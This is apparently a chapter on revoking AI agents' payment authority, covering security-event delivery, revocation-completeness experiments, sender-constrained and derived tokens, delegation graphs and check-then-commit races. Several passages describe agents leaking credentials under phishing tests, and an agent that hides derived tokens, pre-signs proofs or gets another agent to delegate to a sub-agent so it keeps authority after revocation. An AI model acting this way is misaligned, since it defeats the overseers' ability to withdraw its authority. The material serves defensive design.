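Two OpenID Foundation standards can carry a revocation from one system to another. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines streams over which a transmitter sends signed security events to a receiver. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines events for these streams, including "session revoked". The OpenID Foundation describes both specifications as final and lists Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters.

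A "session revoked" event identifies a login session, not an agent's permission to pay, so the receiver needs a record that connects the two. The event can also include the time of the revocation, separate from the time the issuer created the event. In one of the specification's invented examples, these times are 168 seconds apart, long enough for the invoice agent to make eight payments. A receiver can measure the delay by comparing the revocation time with its own clock.

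With push delivery, the transmitter sends each event to the receiver as it occurs. In *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP*, Backman, Jones and colleagues recommend that the receiver validate and store the event, acknowledge it immediately with HTTP status code 202, and do all other processing afterwards. The acknowledgement can therefore go out before any gateway has started refusing the agent, and once it has, the receiver can't rely on the transmitter to send the event again. Backman and colleagues also write that events "are not commands", so receivers may ignore those that don't interest them. Under the framework of Tulshibagwale and colleagues, each deployment decides whether an event is only information or must be enforced by the receiver. A company that relies on these events should agree with its identity provider beforehand on which applies.

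With poll delivery, the receiver requests new events from the transmitter. *Poll-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* (Backman, Jones and colleagues) lets the receiver poll at intervals or keep a request open until an event is available. Polling every 30 seconds can add up to 30 seconds to the delay. Here too, receivers should acknowledge an event before acting on it. A transmitter may discard events left uncollected for too long, so a gateway that reconnects after a day offline may never receive the revocation.

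A stream can also fail to deliver because of its settings. Some transmitters start each stream with no subjects, and the receiver gets events only about those it adds. If nobody adds the invoice agent, the transmitter won't send an event when the agent's authority is revoked. A transmitter may also pause, disable or delete a stream when the receiver has been inactive for too long. Accepting pushed events does not count as activity, so a push receiver must call the stream's management interface from time to time. It can also use that interface to request a test event, but this tests delivery only as far as the receiver, not from the receiver to the gateways.

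### Six stages of a revocation

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the path of a revocation into six stages.

| Stage | What has happened | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The authorization server marks the agent's grant as revoked |
| C1 | The transmitter has queued a signed event | The event is waiting to go out |
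| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event | The company's receiver returns code 202 |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored the event | The event would survive a restart of the receiver |
| C4 | Every gateway has started refusing the old authority and returned a receipt | Both gateways, including the one at E, confirm the change |
| C5 | No protected effect has committed through any gateway during a stated period | The payment service's records show no payment by the agent |

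Let *G* be the set of gateways that might accept the old authority, and *O* the period of observation after the revocation. Liu and colleagues call the revocation complete only if

C0 ∧ ⋀<sub>*g* ∈ *G*</sub> [C4(*g*) ∧ C5(*g*, *O*)].

The formula is satisfied when the issuer has recorded the revocation and every gateway *g* has installed the refusal and let no effect through during *O*. Stages C1 to C3 are evidence of progress but do not appear in the formula. The result covers only the listed gateways, a stated set of calls and the chosen period. If the company forgot to list a third gateway, the formula could be satisfied while the agent made payments through it.

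The finance manager's bound *W* allows for some delay, so a test of a one-minute bound should start observing at 14:01:00.

### Two executions with the same records

Liu and colleagues prove that no detector limited to C0 through C3 can soundly decide whether a revocation is complete. Their proof compares two executions, which the invoice example can illustrate.

In both executions, the authorization server records the revocation at 14:00:00 and queues an event. By 14:00:01 the company's receiver has acknowledged and stored it. The executions differ only in what happens next:

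- **The handoff works.** The receiver passes the event to both gateways, and both install the refusal. At 14:00:20 the agent tries to pay $1,400 through E, and E refuses.
- **The handoff fails.** The connection between the receiver and E is broken. E still accepts token A, so the $1,400 payment goes through.

The detector has the same records whether the handoff failed or everything worked, so it must give the same answer in both cases, however well it analyses them. If it reports that the revocation is complete, it is wrong when the handoff failed, and if it doesn't, it cannot certify a revocation that worked.

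The argument assumes that a handoff can fail without leaving a trace in the earlier stages. A detector can do better with evidence from C4 and C5, or with a stronger guarantee about timing or about how gateways behave when cut off. For example, if every gateway were guaranteed to receive the event within five seconds, the company could rely on the issuer's record and a clock.

Receipts from the gateways are not enough to show that a revocation is complete, because a gateway may have let a payment through before it installed the refusal. Liu and colleagues compared three rules on eight test cases, only one of which was a completed revocation. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly reported completion in the other seven. A rule that stopped at C4 wrongly reported it in five: three involved a violation, one lacked records of effects, and one had an observation period that was still open. The full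 rule made no errors, which is expected because the correct answers follow from the same definition as the rule.

They also built a monitor that applies the full rule. Once the monitor has recorded a forbidden effect, a late receipt from the gateway cannot clear the violation.

### Tests with a broken handoff

Liu and colleagues reproduced the failed handoff on 16 cloud machines, eight of which ran gateways. The other eight ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server), its database, two receivers, two services that produced effects, a program that sent the calls, and a controller that introduced the fault. Receiver A served four gateways and receiver B the other four. Each of the 225 calls would create a file or add a row to a database. The researchers counted the files and rows directly instead of relying on the gateways' replies.

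The researchers ran 30 blocks, each with three phases. In the normal phase, both receivers passed the revocation on, and the gateways refused all 225 calls. In the fault phase, a firewall rule blocked only receiver B's messages to the gateways. Receiver B still returned code 202 and stored the event, but its four gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and every one produced an effect. In the recovery phase, they removed the rule, and the gateways again refused all 225 calls. In half the blocks, the fault phase came before the normal phase, so the order doesn't explain the result.

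Repeating the whole experiment on a second set of 16 machines gave the same counts. In each run, the fault phases produced 3,360 forbidden effects, and the normal and recovery phases produced none.

The test layout predetermined the share of calls that got through, 49.78%. Receiver B served four of the eight gateways, and the researchers had spread the calls almost evenly among all eight. If the fault had cut off one gateway instead of four, about 28 of the 225 calls (12%) would have gone through. The 49.78% therefore does not estimate how often revocations fail in practice, even though the researchers ran the same layout 60 times. The experiment does show that an identity server can record a revocation as delivered while half the gateways still allow calls.

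Polling may not repair a failed push. In a smaller test, Keycloak had already marked the pushed event as delivered, so the receiver had nothing to collect when it polled. A receiver set up for polling from the start did collect its event, and its gateway then refused all 225 calls. Liu and colleagues conclude that a repair should start from missing gateway receipts, use a separate record of revocations, or keep the event pending until every gateway enforces the revocation.

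They also tried the fault on other systems. The table gives the results, and its first row shows a single block of the main experiment.

| Test | Allowed after normal delivery | Allowed under the fault | Effects under the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 machines | 0 of 225 calls | 112 of 225 | 112 |
| OPA, a separately maintained policy engine | 0 of 225 | 112 of 225 | 112 |
| Two tool calls that a model had generated | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 |
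| Live agent | 0 of 31 | 344 of 344 | 145 |

In the OPA test, the fault affected the engine that controlled files, and 112 of the 225 calls happened to concern files, so the second figure of 112 does not independently confirm the first.

The live test ran GPT-4.1 mini in an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a set of tasks for agents that use MCP tools. The agent attempted ten tasks twice under each of three conditions: no revocation, normal delivery and the fault. When its first tool call finished, the test held back the result, revoked the session and waited for both receivers to verify the event. The agent then got the result and could retry, change tools or stop.

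With normal delivery, the agent made 31 more calls across 17 of the 20 runs. The gateways refused them all, and no effects followed. Under the fault, the agent made 344 more calls across 18 runs. All of them got through, producing 145 effects across 16 runs. The agent made no further calls in the other runs of either condition.

The two totals don't cover the same set of calls, because the agent averaged fewer than two further calls per run after refusals, compared with 19 when the calls succeeded. The agent completed only 4 of its 60 tasks, so the test shows that forbidden effects can occur but not how often they would in normal work. The researchers themselves wrote the gateways, the receivers and the link between Keycloak's sessions and the agents' authority. Keycloak's support for these events was still experimental.

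### The cost of repair

Liu and colleagues simulated ten ways of distributing revocations to 1,000 gateways. They set requirements in advance, including a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway. One method combined push delivery, repairs between gateways, and a log that the gateways could read. The simulation then suppressed delivery to some gateways.

| Deliveries suppressed | Method | Stale calls allowed per gateway | Messages per gateway |
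|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Push with repair | 0.9 | 8.0 |
| 20% | Polling a log | 50.5 | 6.0 |
| 50% | Push with repair | 1.7 | 9.5 |
| 50% | Polling a log | 50.5 | 6.0 |

Push with repair allowed far fewer calls on withdrawn authority. But at 50% suppression it exceeded the message limit and so failed the researchers' own test. They reported the failure and left the limit unchanged. For payments, the limit seems too strict, because 3.5 extra messages per gateway would matter very little compared with 49 unauthorised payments. The simulation used simplified versions of the ten methods, so its results are weak evidence about particular products.

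A second hypothesis was that a "risk-aware" schedule would reduce both harm and unauthorised effects by at least 30% compared with a uniform one. It failed on actual task records from 204 runs of MCPMark tasks, where both measures were slightly worse under the risk-aware schedule. The difference in harm was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.28 to 0.53, so the data do not show which schedule was better.

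Checking for completion also takes time. The monitor took 3.8 seconds to store receipts from 1,024 gateways and 10.2 seconds to store 10,000 observations of effects. After storage, it produced a verdict within about 25 milliseconds. A company with two gateways would hardly notice the delay, but a large platform would need a faster way to store these records.

### When a gateway cannot be reached

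No message can reach a gateway that is cut off, so the company has to decide beforehand what the gateway at E will do when it receives no updates. If E *fails open*, it continues to accept payments using the last information it received, and a revoked agent can pay until its token expires. If E *fails closed*, it refuses payments once its information is too old.

To make E fail closed, the authorization server could send each gateway a signed list of current revocations every ten seconds, marked with its creation time. E would refuse all payments whenever its latest list was more than *a* seconds old. If the finance manager revokes the agent's authority at time *t*, every list created after *t* includes the revocation. If E hasn't received the revocation, its latest list dates from before *t* and becomes too old by *t* + *a*. If each clock may be wrong by up to ε, E can accept a payment from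 the agent no later than *t* + *a* + 2ε.

This limit holds even if no message arrives. With *a* set to 60 seconds and accurate clocks, the agent at its usual pace could make three more payments through E instead of 21. A payment E already accepted may still commit a little later, as at C.

E must measure the list's age from when it was created, not when it arrived. Otherwise an attacker could hold back a list created at 13:59 and deliver it at 14:05, and E would treat it as new. The list must also reach the gateway itself. In the 16-machine experiment, receiver B had up-to-date information throughout the fault, but its gateways did not.

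Failing closed also stops legitimate work, because E cannot distinguish a missed revocation from no change. If E normally handles λ legitimate payments a minute and loses contact for *D* minutes, it refuses about λ(*D* − *a*) of them, with *a* in minutes. At ten payments a minute, a 30-minute outage would block about 290 payments. Raising the limit to ten minutes would reduce this to about 200, but would let the agent use E until token A expired at 14:07.

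Liu and colleagues' simulation included a stricter version in which gateways checked the current status on every request and refused the request if they got no answer. With 20% suppression, legitimate callers lost 20% of their availability, and the method used 600 messages per gateway. A gateway that may rely on a recent list for a minute should lose less availability during short interruptions because it can keep working.

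The company can reduce the loss by letting callers switch gateways. If only E loses contact, payroll can use the other gateway, which will still refuse the agent. The company could also accept older lists for small payments than for large ones, in line with Rivest's argument about certificates. For high-impact work, Liu and colleagues suggest pausing new calls until receipts arrive or checking each call with the issuer, but they do not recommend one policy for every application.

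With a one-minute limit, the finance manager can count on E to refuse the agent's new requests after 14:01:00, allowing for clock error, even if no receipt has arrived. The company should test this beforehand by disconnecting E and checking that it stops accepting payments on time. The manager still needs the payment service's records to find out whether the agent paid anyone through E during that minute.

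## Copied credentials and sub-agents

At 14:00:00 the sub-agent at B has a copy of token A, and the finance manager may not know that the copy exists. A tool broker avoids this problem by giving agents no credentials that work outside the broker. But an agent that calls services directly can extend its authority to a sub-agent in three ways, all of which people call copying. It can send the sub-agent the same token, give it a new token derived from the original, or act as a *relay* by keeping the token and making payments at the sub-agent's request.

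| | What the sub-agent at B holds | What stops its payments after 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | The same token as the agent | Refusing token A |
| Derived token | A different, usually weaker token | Refusing token A, if the service can connect the two |
| Relay | No token | Refusing the agent, which makes the payments |

The payment service cannot tell two copies of a token apart, so once it refuses token A, it refuses every copy. It therefore can't refuse the sub-agent's copy and still accept the agent's. Relays cause the most trouble when the company wants to stop only the sub-agent. If the finance manager withdraws the sub-agent's authority but leaves the agent's in place, the sub-agent can send its invoices to the agent, which pays them with a valid token.

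### Stolen and disclosed tokens

In August 2025 an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies connect to their customer records at Salesforce. The attacker exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's account of the attacks (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), dates them from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 20 August Drift's owner, Salesloft, worked with Salesforce to revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reports Google's figure of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

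The attacker had searched the exported data for passwords and cloud access keys, which could keep working after these tokens were revoked, until their owners replaced them. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to access a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in the platform or connected to it as potentially compromised.

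Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, points out that the affected organisations each checked Drift's tokens separately and had no shared way to learn of a revocation. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, heard about the theft on 23 August, three days after the revocation. The Salesforce tokens had already stopped working, but until then Cloudflare had no notice that it should replace the 104 API tokens Kolhe lists among its stolen data. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which sells tools for this problem.

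Agents can also give their credentials away. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests that Okta ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with several models. One agent, told only to fill in a web form, entered its stored passwords and keys in the email field. It was running on a model designed to work without the usual safeguards. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent a screenshot containing an OAuth token to a chat that the testers treated as attacker-controlled. In another test, an agent supplied the refresh token for a Gmail account and then warned that the user should revoke it. Some agents running on Claude models refused risky requests. These are single demonstrations, so they show that agents can disclose credentials but not how often they do.

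### Tokens tied to a key

A *sender-constrained token* makes a stolen copy much less useful, because a service accepts the token only with proof that the caller has a particular private key. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) defines one way to do this. The agent's program creates a private key, which signs messages, and a matching public key, which others use to check the signatures. When the program requests token A at 13:57, it proves that it has the private key, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key.

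Suppose the agent pays a supplier $1,400 at 13:59:40:

1. Its program writes a short proof containing the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of token A. A *hash* is a short code computed from some data, and in practice different data gives a different code.
2. The program signs the proof with the private key and sends it with the token and the payment request.
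3. The payment service checks the signature and compares the method, address and hash with the request it received.
4. It checks that the proof is recent. If it keeps a record of identifiers, it also checks that nobody has used this one before.
5. It checks that the key behind the signature is the one tied to token A.

The service refuses the payment if any check fails. The sub-agent at B has the token but not the private key, so it can't sign a proof for a payment at 14:00:20. If it has also copied the proof from 13:59:40, the service can recognise that proof's identifier and refuse the payment.

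This last protection is weaker with two gateways. If they serve the same address but don't share a record of identifiers, each could accept the same proof once while it is still recent. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that strict single-use checks may not be feasible when several servers share an address. The proof also doesn't cover the contents of the request, so someone with the token and an unused proof could attach them to a payment for a different amount or supplier. DPoP relies on the encrypted connection to keep outsiders from doing this.

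An agent can prepare proofs in advance to keep its access. At 13:58 it could sign 21 of them, dated from 14:00:20 to 14:07:00, and send them to the sub-agent along with the token. Fett and colleagues describe a similar case where a bank employee prepares proofs on a bank computer and uses them on another machine to avoid the bank's audit controls. The service can prevent this by requiring every proof to include a *nonce*, a recent value that the service chooses and the client cannot predict. Without nonces, the prepared proofs work only while token A is valid, because each contains that token's hash. Fett and colleagues therefore recommend short-lived access tokens for services that don't use nonces.

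*OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, ties the token to the connection instead. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Normally only the server presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, but in *mutual TLS* the client must do so too. The authorization server can put a hash of the agent's certificate in token A. When the agent connects, the payment service compares that hash with the hash of the certificate used for the connection. If the sub-agent connects with its own certificate, the hashes don't match and the service must refuse the request. The agent also has no separate proofs that it could prepare and pass on.

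A client that has registered to use certificate-bound tokens can still request a token over an ordinary connection. Campbell and colleagues let the authorization server either return an error or issue a token that is not tied to a certificate. The company should have its server return an error, and have the payment service refuse any token without a certificate hash.

The certificate can come from a *workload identity* system, in which the platform running a program gives it credentials that identify it, so the company doesn't have to distribute keys by hand. But if the platform treats the agent and its sub-agent as the same program and gives both access to the same certificate and key, the sub-agent can also use token A.

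Neither DPoP nor mutual TLS stops a relay. If the sub-agent asks the agent to pay an invoice, the agent's program uses its own key and the payment service receives a valid request. An intruder who can run code inside that program can make such requests without going through the model. Fett and colleagues warn that DPoP no longer guarantees security in this case. Even if the private key is in hardware that won't export it, the intruder can use it to sign new proofs while the program is online.

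Tying token A to a key does not revoke it, so the agent can keep using the token until 14:07 at any gateway that hasn't received the revocation. But only a program with access to the key can make new proofs, so the company could also intervene by controlling that access. Subramanian and Sengupta propose keeping an agent's keys in a "credential wallet", a separate program that signs for the agent without revealing the keys to the model. If the company controlled such a wallet, it could turn off signing at 14:00. The agent then couldn't make new proofs, even for payments through the gateway at E, although it could still use any it had already prepared.

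Key binding might have limited the Drift theft. The network addresses that Larsen and colleagues associate with the attacker include some that belong to rented cloud servers and to exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. This suggests that the stolen tokens worked from machines outside Drift's systems. Sender-constrained tokens would have failed there if Drift had kept the private keys out of the attacker's reach, but the attacker could have stolen any keys stored beside the tokens.

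### Weaker tokens made from stronger ones

A company may want sub-agents to have their own tokens, with tighter limits than the agent's. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) compares three ways for one program to give another limited access to a service. The first program can forward the second's requests, ask the service for a new restricted credential, or derive a restricted credential itself. The paper's design, the *macaroon*, uses the last method, which requires no contact with the service.

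A macaroon is a bearer token that lists its own restrictions, called caveats. It depends on an HMAC, a function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code for a message, but nobody can feasibly recover the key from the code. In the invoice example, the payment service has a secret key K, and the codes form a chain:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "grant 81")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "amount <= 2000")
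s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount <= 500")
```

The service computes `s0` and `s1`, then gives the agent a macaroon containing the grant number, the $2,000 limit and `s1`. The agent wants the sub-agent to pay only small invoices, so it adds a $500 limit, using `s1` as the key to compute `s2`. It gives the sub-agent a macaroon containing the grant number, both limits and `s2`. The sub-agent could add another restriction in the same way. It can't remove the $500 limit, because that would require `s1`, which it can't recover from `s2`.

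When the sub-agent requests a payment, the service starts with K and recomputes the chain from the grant number and the limits in the macaroon. It checks that the result matches `s2` and that the payment is within both limits. If the sub-agent had deleted or changed a limit, the result would not match `s2`.

Only a service with the secret key can check a macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge as a disadvantage. *Biscuit* (Couprie, 2021) presented a token that also lets holders add restrictions but uses public-key signatures, so any service can check it without holding a secret that could be used to forge tokens. Issuers and holders write the restrictions in a small logic language. The project continues at the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source software and lists a progress review in July 2026.

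In both designs, the issuer cannot list the tokens that holders have derived. The agent computes `s2` on its own machine and sends no message to the company or the payment service. At 14:00 the company's records show one macaroon, for grant 81, but the agent and its sub-agents may have derived many others. The issuer has no evidence of a derived token until someone uses it. The company could ask the agent for a list, but an agent trying to keep its access could leave some out.

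### Revoking tokens the issuer has never seen

The company can stop all the derived tokens without finding them. Every token in the example contains "grant 81", and no holder can change that number without invalidating the code. If the payment service refuses grant 81, the agent's macaroon and every token derived from it stop working.

A shared root epoch has the same effect. The issuer puts the current value of the epoch counter in the original macaroon, so every descendant inherits it and stops working when the company advances the counter. The service only has to store the current value instead of a growing list of revoked grants. But if payroll's tokens used the same counter, payroll would need new tokens too. A separate counter for each agent avoids this.

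Stopping the sub-agent without stopping the agent requires an identifier for each link in the chain. Biscuit's Haskell library can extract a list of revocation identifiers from a token. Suppose the agent's token has the identifier *r*₀, the sub-agent's has *r*₀ and *r*₁, and a token that the sub-agent derived for a helper has *r*₀, *r*₁ and *r*₂. If the payment service refuses every token containing *r*₁, the sub-agent and its helper lose access but the agent keeps it.

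To revoke only the sub-agent's token, the company has to know its identifier, *r*₁. A cooperative agent can report *r*₁ when it derives the token, and the payment service can record it when the sub-agent first pays. An uncooperative agent could keep *r*₁ secret, or replace the sub-agent's token as soon as the company revokes it. If the company distrusts the agent, it should revoke *r*₀, even though this stops the agent as well. The service also needs a source for the revoked identifiers. Biscuit's documentation lists revocation as something the tokens don't provide by themselves, because it requires a record outside the token.

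Macaroons can also require fresh evidence from another service. For example, the original macaroon could require proof, less than a minute old, that grant 81 is still active, and every descendant would inherit this restriction. After the revocation, a status service controlled by the company would stop supplying proofs, and all the tokens would stop working within about a minute, even at the gateway at E, which has not received notice of the revocation but still enforces the restriction. As with a heartbeat, a failure of the status service would stop every agent that depends on it.

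The company could also require the issuer to create every derived token. RFC 8693, the OAuth standard for token exchange, lets the agent send its token to the authorization server and request a different one for the sub-agent. The server can then record which token came from which and refuse further exchanges after 14:00. Each delegation takes an extra request and depends on the server being available. The agent could still skip the exchange and send token A to the sub-agent, so the company should combine exchange with tokens tied to a key.

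South lists chains of sub-agents as an open problem because there are no clear mechanisms for reducing authority at each step. Subramanian and Sengupta propose a chain of signed tokens, each tied to its recipient's identity. In their holiday example, the user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator gives a flight agent $1,500. When the flight agent tries to book a seat, the airline can follow the grants back to the user and refuse if any of them has been revoked. The user can stop all the agents by revoking the coordinator's grant, if the services check the chain.

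The services should also check that each grant is no broader than the one before it. This check alone would not catch overspending across several sub-agents, so someone also has to keep a shared total of what they spend. If the coordinator gave five agents $1,500 each, every grant would be within the $5,000 budget, but the agents could spend $7,500 together.

### Which agents should lose authority

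So far each sub-agent has received its authority from one agent. But suppose the company's purchasing agent also delegates payments to the sub-agent at B, which has a helper of its own:

```
company --> invoice agent -----+
                               +--> sub-agent --> helper
company --> purchasing agent --+
```

If the invoice agent's delegation to the sub-agent ends, the simplest response is a *cascade*, which removes the sub-agent and everything below it. But the purchasing agent has also authorised the sub-agent and may still need it. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose removing only the agents that no longer have any chain of valid delegations from the principal. If *G* is the graph of delegations and *e* is the delegation that someone withdraws, the agents that lose authority are

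*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*}).

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents reachable from the principal by following delegations. The symbol "\" means "without", so the formula gives the agents that were reachable before the withdrawal but not after it. The table applies both methods to the graph above.

| Withdrawn delegation | Agents a cascade removes | Agents VERA's rule removes |
|---|---|---|
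| Invoice agent to sub-agent | Sub-agent, helper | None |
| Company to invoice agent | Invoice agent, sub-agent, helper | Invoice agent |
| Both delegations to the sub-agent | Sub-agent, helper | Sub-agent, helper |

In the last row, a program has to consider both withdrawals together. If it tests each one separately against the original graph, the other delegation still supports the sub-agent each time, so the program removes no agents. This could happen if two managers revoked the delegations at the same time. Liu, Yu and Jiang tested about 40,000 groups of withdrawals on random graphs. In about 21% of the groups, combining the separate answers left at least one agent with authority it should have lost. They think this matters most during incidents, when a company may withdraw several delegations at once.

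A cascade can also remove too few agents if it covers only one organisation's records. If an outside firm runs the helper, the company's own system may remove the sub-agent but not find the helper. VERA avoids this by having organisations sign their delegations, so a service can check a combined graph without asking a central authority.

The service can accept a proof instead of the whole graph. For each agent that keeps its authority, the proof includes a valid chain of delegations. For each agent that loses authority, it includes a signed list of all the delegations the agent has accepted. Without that list, a dishonest party could leave out the purchasing agent's delegation and make the sub-agent appear to have no authority left. The proof must also account for every agent on a signed roster.

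Liu, Yu and Jiang tested VERA on workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which gave 500 runs and 2,000 signed delegations. VERA verified all 500 proofs and rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers. In 320 cases, the withdrawn delegation was to an agent that had another valid source of authority. VERA's rule preserved the agent in all of these cases, while a cascade always removed it.

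The 320 cases test only the software, because the rule by definition keeps agents with another valid path and a cascade does not. The 20 repetitions were deterministic, so the 500 runs cover only 25 different situations, 13 of which included shared agents. These workflows were controlled tests, but Liu, Yu and Jiang also extracted 47 graphs from the code of outside applications, and 31 of the graphs had agents with several parents. Shared agents therefore seem common enough for the choice of rule to matter, although code alone does not show how often anyone revokes a delegation to them.

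For 2,000 agents, calculating which ones lose authority took about two milliseconds. Verifying the proof took about 464 milliseconds, most of it spent checking signatures. A service does this work once per revocation, so it wouldn't slow down each payment. But VERA doesn't deliver revocations, so a gateway that hasn't received one will still calculate that the revoked agents have authority.

The disagreement predates AI agents. In 2001, Hagström and colleagues classified revocations by, among other things, how far they spread to later recipients and whether they override grants from other people. A cascade and VERA's rule both spread a revocation beyond the first recipient, but a cascade also overrides the purchasing agent's grant to the sub-agent, while VERA's rule leaves it in force.

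### Withdrawn authority that returns by a second path

Keeping shared agents active could let the invoice agent get around its revocation. Suppose that at 13:58 it persuades the purchasing agent to delegate payments to the sub-agent. At 14:00 the finance manager withdraws the invoice agent's authority. VERA's rule keeps the sub-agent active because the purchasing agent's delegation is valid, without checking why that delegation was made. The sub-agent then pays the invoices that the invoice agent had already given it.

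There are some protections against this. A path counts only if it leads back to the principal without using the withdrawn delegation, so the invoice agent can't preserve the sub-agent's authority by delegating to it through other agents of its own. The purchasing agent must also have had the authority it passed on. A company could also refuse to count delegations made shortly before a revocation until a person has reviewed them.

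The second path may also carry less authority than the first. If the purchasing agent allowed payments of up to $500 and the invoice agent allowed $2,000, the sub-agent should keep only the $500 limit after the invoice agent's delegation is revoked. VERA's delegations record the resource, action and constraints, and the remaining authority has to be calculated for each permission. A program that checked only whether the sub-agent was still connected to the company could let it keep paying invoices when its only remaining permission was to read them.

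VERA's rule assumes that any one valid path is enough. If the company required both the invoice agent and the purchasing agent to approve a payment, losing either approval should stop it. Liu, Yu and Jiang say that such policies need a different rule. Zhu and Wang's condition for shared work is also stricter than VERA's rule, because someone must explicitly tie the work to a valid second path before that path is enough. "Queued and scheduled actions" explains how to do this for jobs that have already started.

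The better choice depends on why the finance manager is revoking the authority. If the invoice agent's project has ended, a cascade would interrupt the purchasing agent's work for no benefit, so VERA's rule is better. If the manager suspects an attacker controls the invoice agent, the company should stop everything below it and restore the sub-agent after checking the purchasing agent's delegation. The check may delay some valid payments, but a sub-agent that wrongly kept its authority could pay out $6,000 a minute at the invoice agent's usual pace.

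## Races between a revocation and an action

The payment at C passed its check at 13:59:59.9, while the agent still had authority to pay. The finance manager revoked that authority at 14:00:00.0, and the payment service is due to record the transfer as final at 14:00:00.2. Delivering the revocation to both gateways won't stop this payment, because it has already passed through one of them.

C is an example of a *time-of-check to time-of-use race*, in which a program checks a condition and then acts on the result, but the condition can change in between. *CWE-367*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives a classic Unix example. A highly privileged program checks that a user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. If the user replaces the file with a link to a protected one between those two steps, the program writes to the protected file.

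Agents are exposed to these races because they often plan an action well before they carry it out. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the race as common and exploitable across ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change after an agent has planned its next click. At C, however, only the permission changes, while the invoice and the supplier's details stay the same.

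### Why a faster check is not enough

The gap at C lasts 0.3 seconds. Since the agent pays once every 20 seconds, a revocation at a random moment has a 1.5% chance of falling in such a gap. Cutting the gap to 10 milliseconds would reduce the chance to 0.05%. A platform that revoked 10,000 such agents at once could then expect about five late payments instead of 150. MITRE suggests shortening the gap when a program cannot avoid it, but warns that this "will not fix the problem".

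An agent that expects to lose its access can send many requests at once. If 50 payments pass the authorization check just before the agent's access is revoked at 14:00, all 50 can commit afterwards, however short the gap between check and commit is.

The gap has no dependable upper limit either. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, explains that adding another check just before a write doesn't help, because the program can pause between the check and the write. Some programs stop for several minutes to reclaim memory. Networks can also delay a request after the program sends it, and in one incident at GitHub they delayed packets for about 90 seconds. With that delay, the payment at C would commit at about 14:01:30, breaking a one-minute bound.

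In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested ways to reduce these races in agents on a benchmark of 66 tasks. They combined rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and "tool-fusing", which merges separate tool calls. Together these measures reduced vulnerabilities in the agents' executed trajectories from 12% to 8%. The reduction is useful, but a finance manager could not base *W* on it.

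### What "before" means across two systems

The authorization server records the revocation and the payment service records the payment, each using its own clock. If the clocks differ by more than 0.2 seconds, the records can show the payment at C committing before the revocation.

Tokens, as well as clocks, can put events in order. *Zanzibar*, by Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, describes how Google's permission system uses them when one event leads to another. In the paper's example, Alice removes Bob's access to a document and then asks Charlie to add new text. Bob should not see the new text, but a server using an old copy of the permissions might show it to him. To prevent this, the system stores a token with each new version of the document, and later checks must use permissions at least as recent as the token.

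The company could use the same method if the finance manager revoked the agent's authority and then released a batch of new invoices. A gateway with older permissions would have to update them before deciding whether the agent could pay one of those invoices.

This method doesn't settle C, because the payment was already on its way when the manager revoked the authority, and neither event led to the other. Google's system checks a proposed change to a document against the latest permissions, but Pang and colleagues don't require the application to save the change in the same transaction. The permissions could therefore change between the check and the save.

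For C, a single system has to determine the order of revocations and payments, and the payment service is best placed to do so because it controls the commit. A revocation comes before a payment if it takes effect at the payment service before the payment commits, so *W* has to include the time the revocation takes to reach the service.

### Checking and committing in one step

If the payment service keeps the record of authority in the same database as its payments, it can check and commit in one *transaction*. The database carries out all the steps of a transaction or none of them, and can keep other changes from coming between them:

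```
begin transaction
    if the agent's grant is revoked: refuse
    record the payment as final
end transaction
```

The gateway's check at 13:59:59.9 is then only provisional. When the payment service checks again at 14:00:00.2, it finds the revocation and refuses the payment.

If the transaction had started just before 14:00:00.0, the database could lock the grant and make the revocation wait until the payment had committed. The payment would then precede the revocation and be legitimate. Santos-Grueiro tested this by withdrawing an approval between the check and the write. The withdrawal waited for the write to finish when there was a lock, but without one the write went through after the approval had been withdrawn.

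The transaction that performs the action has to check that the agent still has authority. Many web services support the If-Match request header, which applies a change only if the resource is still at the version the caller specifies. This check is atomic, but revoking an agent's approval to pay an invoice doesn't change the invoice, so the version still matches and the payment goes through.

### Reservations

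A single database transaction is usually impossible when different organisations run the approval service and the payment service. For this case, Santos-Grueiro proposes a *reservation*, a short-lived permission for one exact effect. The approval service checks the agent's authority and issues a reservation that specifies the payment, the invoice version, an expiry time and a random identifier. The payment service accepts the reservation and marks its identifier as used in the same transaction that commits the payment.

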